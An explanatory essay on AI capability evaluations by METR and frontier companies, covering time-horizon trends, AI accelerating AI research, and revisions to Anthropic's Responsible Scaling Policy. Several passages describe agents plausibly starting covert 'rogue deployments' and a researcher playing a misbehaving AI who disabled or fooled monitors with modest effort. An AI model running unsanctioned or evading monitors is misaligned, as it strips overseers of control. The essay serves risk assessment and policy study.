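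The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Correcting upward by that factor would turn 13 hours 25 minutes into about 31 hours. The error would affect the comparison with the dangers less, because METR judged the dangers partly from its experience with earlier models measured on the same scale.

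More fundamentally, one of the two dangers can itself break the trend. If AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate can start to rise long before research goes ten times faster. METR later looked for this effect at Anthropic, using the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. With models from all developers included, growth was only 1.4 times as fast as before.

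If time horizons sped up as much as Anthropic's index did, a six-month bound could fail quickly. A time horizon that starts at 2 hours 42 minutes and doubles every four months reaches about 9 hours after seven months. If it doubles every two months, it reaches about 30 hours, well past METR's outer bound, even though research would still be only about twice as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

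### From single models to whole companies

METR's original method, used in November 2025, was to test a new model and check that it was on trend before extrapolating. By June 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol was evaluated, the measurements had become unreliable, so METR relied on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is reasonable evidence about a typical new model, but it can't reveal a break from the trend, because it assumes that the trend still holds.

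By then METR had already begun to assess companies as a whole. In May it published its study of internal models at the four companies as its first Frontier Risk Report. METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the company would catch them. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without anyone's knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

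This argument depends more on the people and software monitoring agents than on limits to what the agents can do. To test the monitoring, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR therefore thought current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat, because the models need written reasoning for hard tasks. According to information METR had from the companies, the architecture of their most capable models ruled out long chains of serial reasoning without writing it out.

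METR also stopped treating full automation as the only point that matters in AI research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. To assess that speed-up itself, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

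With this access, METR could look for a break in the trend as it happened, which it couldn't do from outside OpenAI in 2025. The public still can't check much of the result because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes similar work with other developers, covering the models' behavior, the company's control over them, and the acceleration of research. METR also still measures time horizons. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful,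 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

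## Company capability thresholds when danger cannot be ruled out

METR can publish a wide interval and leave readers to interpret it, but a company about to release a model has to decide which safeguards the model needs. Several AI companies have dealt with inconclusive tests by setting a capability threshold for each serious danger and treating a model as dangerous unless they can show that it is well below the threshold.

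### Counting "don't know" as "yes"

Tests may show that a model is clearly below a threshold or clearly above it, or they may leave the question open. Under this rule, the company uses its ordinary safeguards only if

U + m < T

Here T is the threshold, U is the highest ability consistent with the test results, and m is a safety margin. The company uses T in place of L, the least ability the harm requires, so it also has to set T low enough.

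A company reasons conservatively when it adds safeguards because it can't rule out danger, even though the model may be harmless. If the model is harmless, nobody needed the safeguards, and a filter blocks legitimate questions from biologists unnecessarily.

Whether that cost is justified depends on how expensive the precaution is. Suppose extra safeguards cost $10 million and would halve the chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. They are worth using if the chance of the attack without them is above one in 5,000, and few tests could make an assessor confident that it was lower. If the only adequate precaution were a delay that cost $10 billion and also halved the chance, the chance would have to be above 20%. The company also pays for the precaution, while most of the damage would fall on other people. So companies can easily afford to follow the rule when precautions are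 cheap, but expensive precautions give them a strong incentive to find a model safe.

### Cheap tests first

Thorough tests are slow and expensive, so companies test in stages. Anthropic sets its thresholds in a document called the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version that Anthropic introduced in October 2024 worked roughly as follows:

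1. Staff checked whether a model had advanced enough to need full testing. The trigger was four times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements after training.
2. If so, they tested it thoroughly and wrote a report arguing that it was far enough below each threshold. The report went to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.
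3. If they couldn't make that case, the company had to add the next set of safeguards and test further to confirm that the model didn't need an even stronger set.

The full tests can themselves be done in stages. A set of written questions about viruses is easy to run, and if a model does badly enough on it, testers may be able to stop there. If the model does as well as experts, testers still don't know whether it could help a novice in a laboratory, so they may need a trial with volunteers. The trial serves the same purpose as refinement in software verification. Testers should design the written test to favor false alarms over missed dangers, because the trial can correct a false alarm but won't be run on a model that the written test wrongly cleared.

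The 2023 policy specified the tests in advance. Anthropic replaced them with a written case for each model because fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests changed often. But Anthropic did not define "far enough" with a number. The earlier policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. Some of its early tests also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers.

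### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), although it had not established that the model needed them. They include classifiers that scan conversations and block dangerous ones, and tighter security for the model's weights. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed release with these safeguards despite the uncertainty, after a follow-up assessment.

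Other companies did much the same. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models in 2025 with added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It took the same approach to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

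Google DeepMind built a margin into its tests by placing an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for hacking. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might within months, so the company began preparing its response. An alert threshold is useful only if the gap between it and the critical level is larger than the progress a company makes between tests.

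Once a company stops claiming that its model is incapable of harm, its case for safety depends on its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had made the cautious decision about Opus 4, but it did not apply one of the main precautions to those conversations.

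### Running out of tests that models fail

As in biology, tests for AI research became inconclusive. A model would cross Anthropic's threshold in this area if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Test results had been enough to rule this out for earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored too high for the tests to rule it out.

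Anthropic instead relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not do the job. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Researchers who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that benchmarks don't measure. But these 16 all worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they had probably seen many of the same successes and failures, so their answers weren't 16 independent pieces of evidence.

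Anthropic didn't rely on the survey alone. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy required it to explain the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic hadn't settled whether Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold, but in this respect it treated the model as if it had, and published a report on the model's sabotage risk. It had promised to do so for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

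A benchmark can help set an upper limit on a model's ability only while the model still fails many of its tasks. Once a model passes nearly all of them, its score shows only that its ability is at least what the hardest tasks require. Opus 4.6 succeeded on over 80% of the tasks METR used to measure time horizons and could reliably do all but about a dozen, which is why the upper limit on its time horizon was so uncertain.

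A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, argued that this problem would get worse because harder benchmarks cost more and take longer to build. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024, and models were close to saturating it about a year later. Adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's collection, with two people timed on each task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. That alone could easily cost more than $1 million, and models might master the tasks before the set was ready. The researcher predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities.

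The researcher also considered other kinds of evidence:

- **Trials with people** measure how much AI helps them in practice, but can take months, during which companies may release new models.
- **Forecasts and surveys** are quicker, but outside forecasters may lack important information and the public may distrust a company's own staff.
- **Outside auditors** with access to confidential information could avoid both problems, but the public would have to trust them.

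A commenter suggested testing models on unsolved problems. Each problem would be a reliable test only once, because its solution may then enter the training data of later models. A model's failure would also prove little, since an unsolved problem in mathematics may be much harder than causing the harm that worries the assessor.

The researcher pointed out that all these methods are meant to show that AI is not yet dangerous, and that at some point it will be. Better tests can lower U toward the model's real ability, but not below it.

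Later evidence supports the claim that measurement is getting harder, though it is too early to judge the forecast for 2027. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

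### From thresholds to arguments

Two weeks after its decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which keeps capability thresholds but no longer attaches a fixed list of future safeguards to them. It recommends that every developer whose models cross a threshold make a "strong argument" that the models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, but it did not promise to meet the more demanding recommendations alone.

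The new policy also requires a public risk report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's released models and some internal ones. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. The threshold for AI research has changed several times.

| In force from | A model or company crosses the threshold when |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher; a second, higher threshold covers a dramatic acceleration of progress |
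| February 2026 | a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| July 2026 | models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains what doubling the pace of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so the pace has doubled if Anthropic achieves that gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace.

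The rewrite also changed what happens when the evidence is unclear. The 2024 version required staff to show that a model was far from the threshold. Under the new versions, the threshold for AI research counts as met once Anthropic determines that it has been. An undecided case therefore no longer automatically triggers stronger measures, although Anthropic must still discuss it in its risk reports.

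### Did Anthropic break a commitment?

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would stop training and releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if it paused while less careful companies continued. It also said that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* (2026).

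Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had said the company might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was binding. One commenter on the essay recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it.

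Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that fixed levels were valuable because they forced Anthropic either to do what it had promised, even if that became expensive, or to admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy Anthropic judges its own arguments, and a company can always produce one that convinces itself. Mowshowitz adds that the measures planned for automated research deal mainly with misuse and existing bad behavior, not with the danger that AI improves itself very quickly.

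Anthropic had already relaxed one threshold in 2024. Until then, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for more testing instead. That may have been correct, but a threshold the company can move offers outsiders little protection.

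Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could require very costly safeguards. They prefer an open admission to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

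The critics are right that the new policy constrains Anthropic less. Anthropic is also right about the ambiguity, as the survey on Opus 4.6 shows, but under a rule for cases where danger cannot be ruled out, ambiguity was a reason for more caution. The burden of that caution explains the change better than the ambiguity does. Anthropic kept the protections it could maintain alone and made the most burdensome ones depend on what other companies do.

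### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic no longer relies on a single test of ability. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight main claims about the danger that models might pursue goals of their own. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Others concern how the models tend to behave, whether monitoring would limit the harm, and whether Anthropic has thought of the relevant threats. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

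Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to research accelerating by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR had seen the private version and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. That would not have been enough under the 2024 rule, because 1.97 is too close to 2.

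In early November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this.

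Zinner explains that a forecast can be the more cautious basis because, by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and regular checks of its models' behavior. It also has to seek outside review of any risk report on models that meet the threshold if it redacts so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. It promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, in which case it would wait until it can make a strong argument for safety.

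Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much it expects progress to speed up. It redacted its forecasts for those models, among other material, from METR's public assessment.
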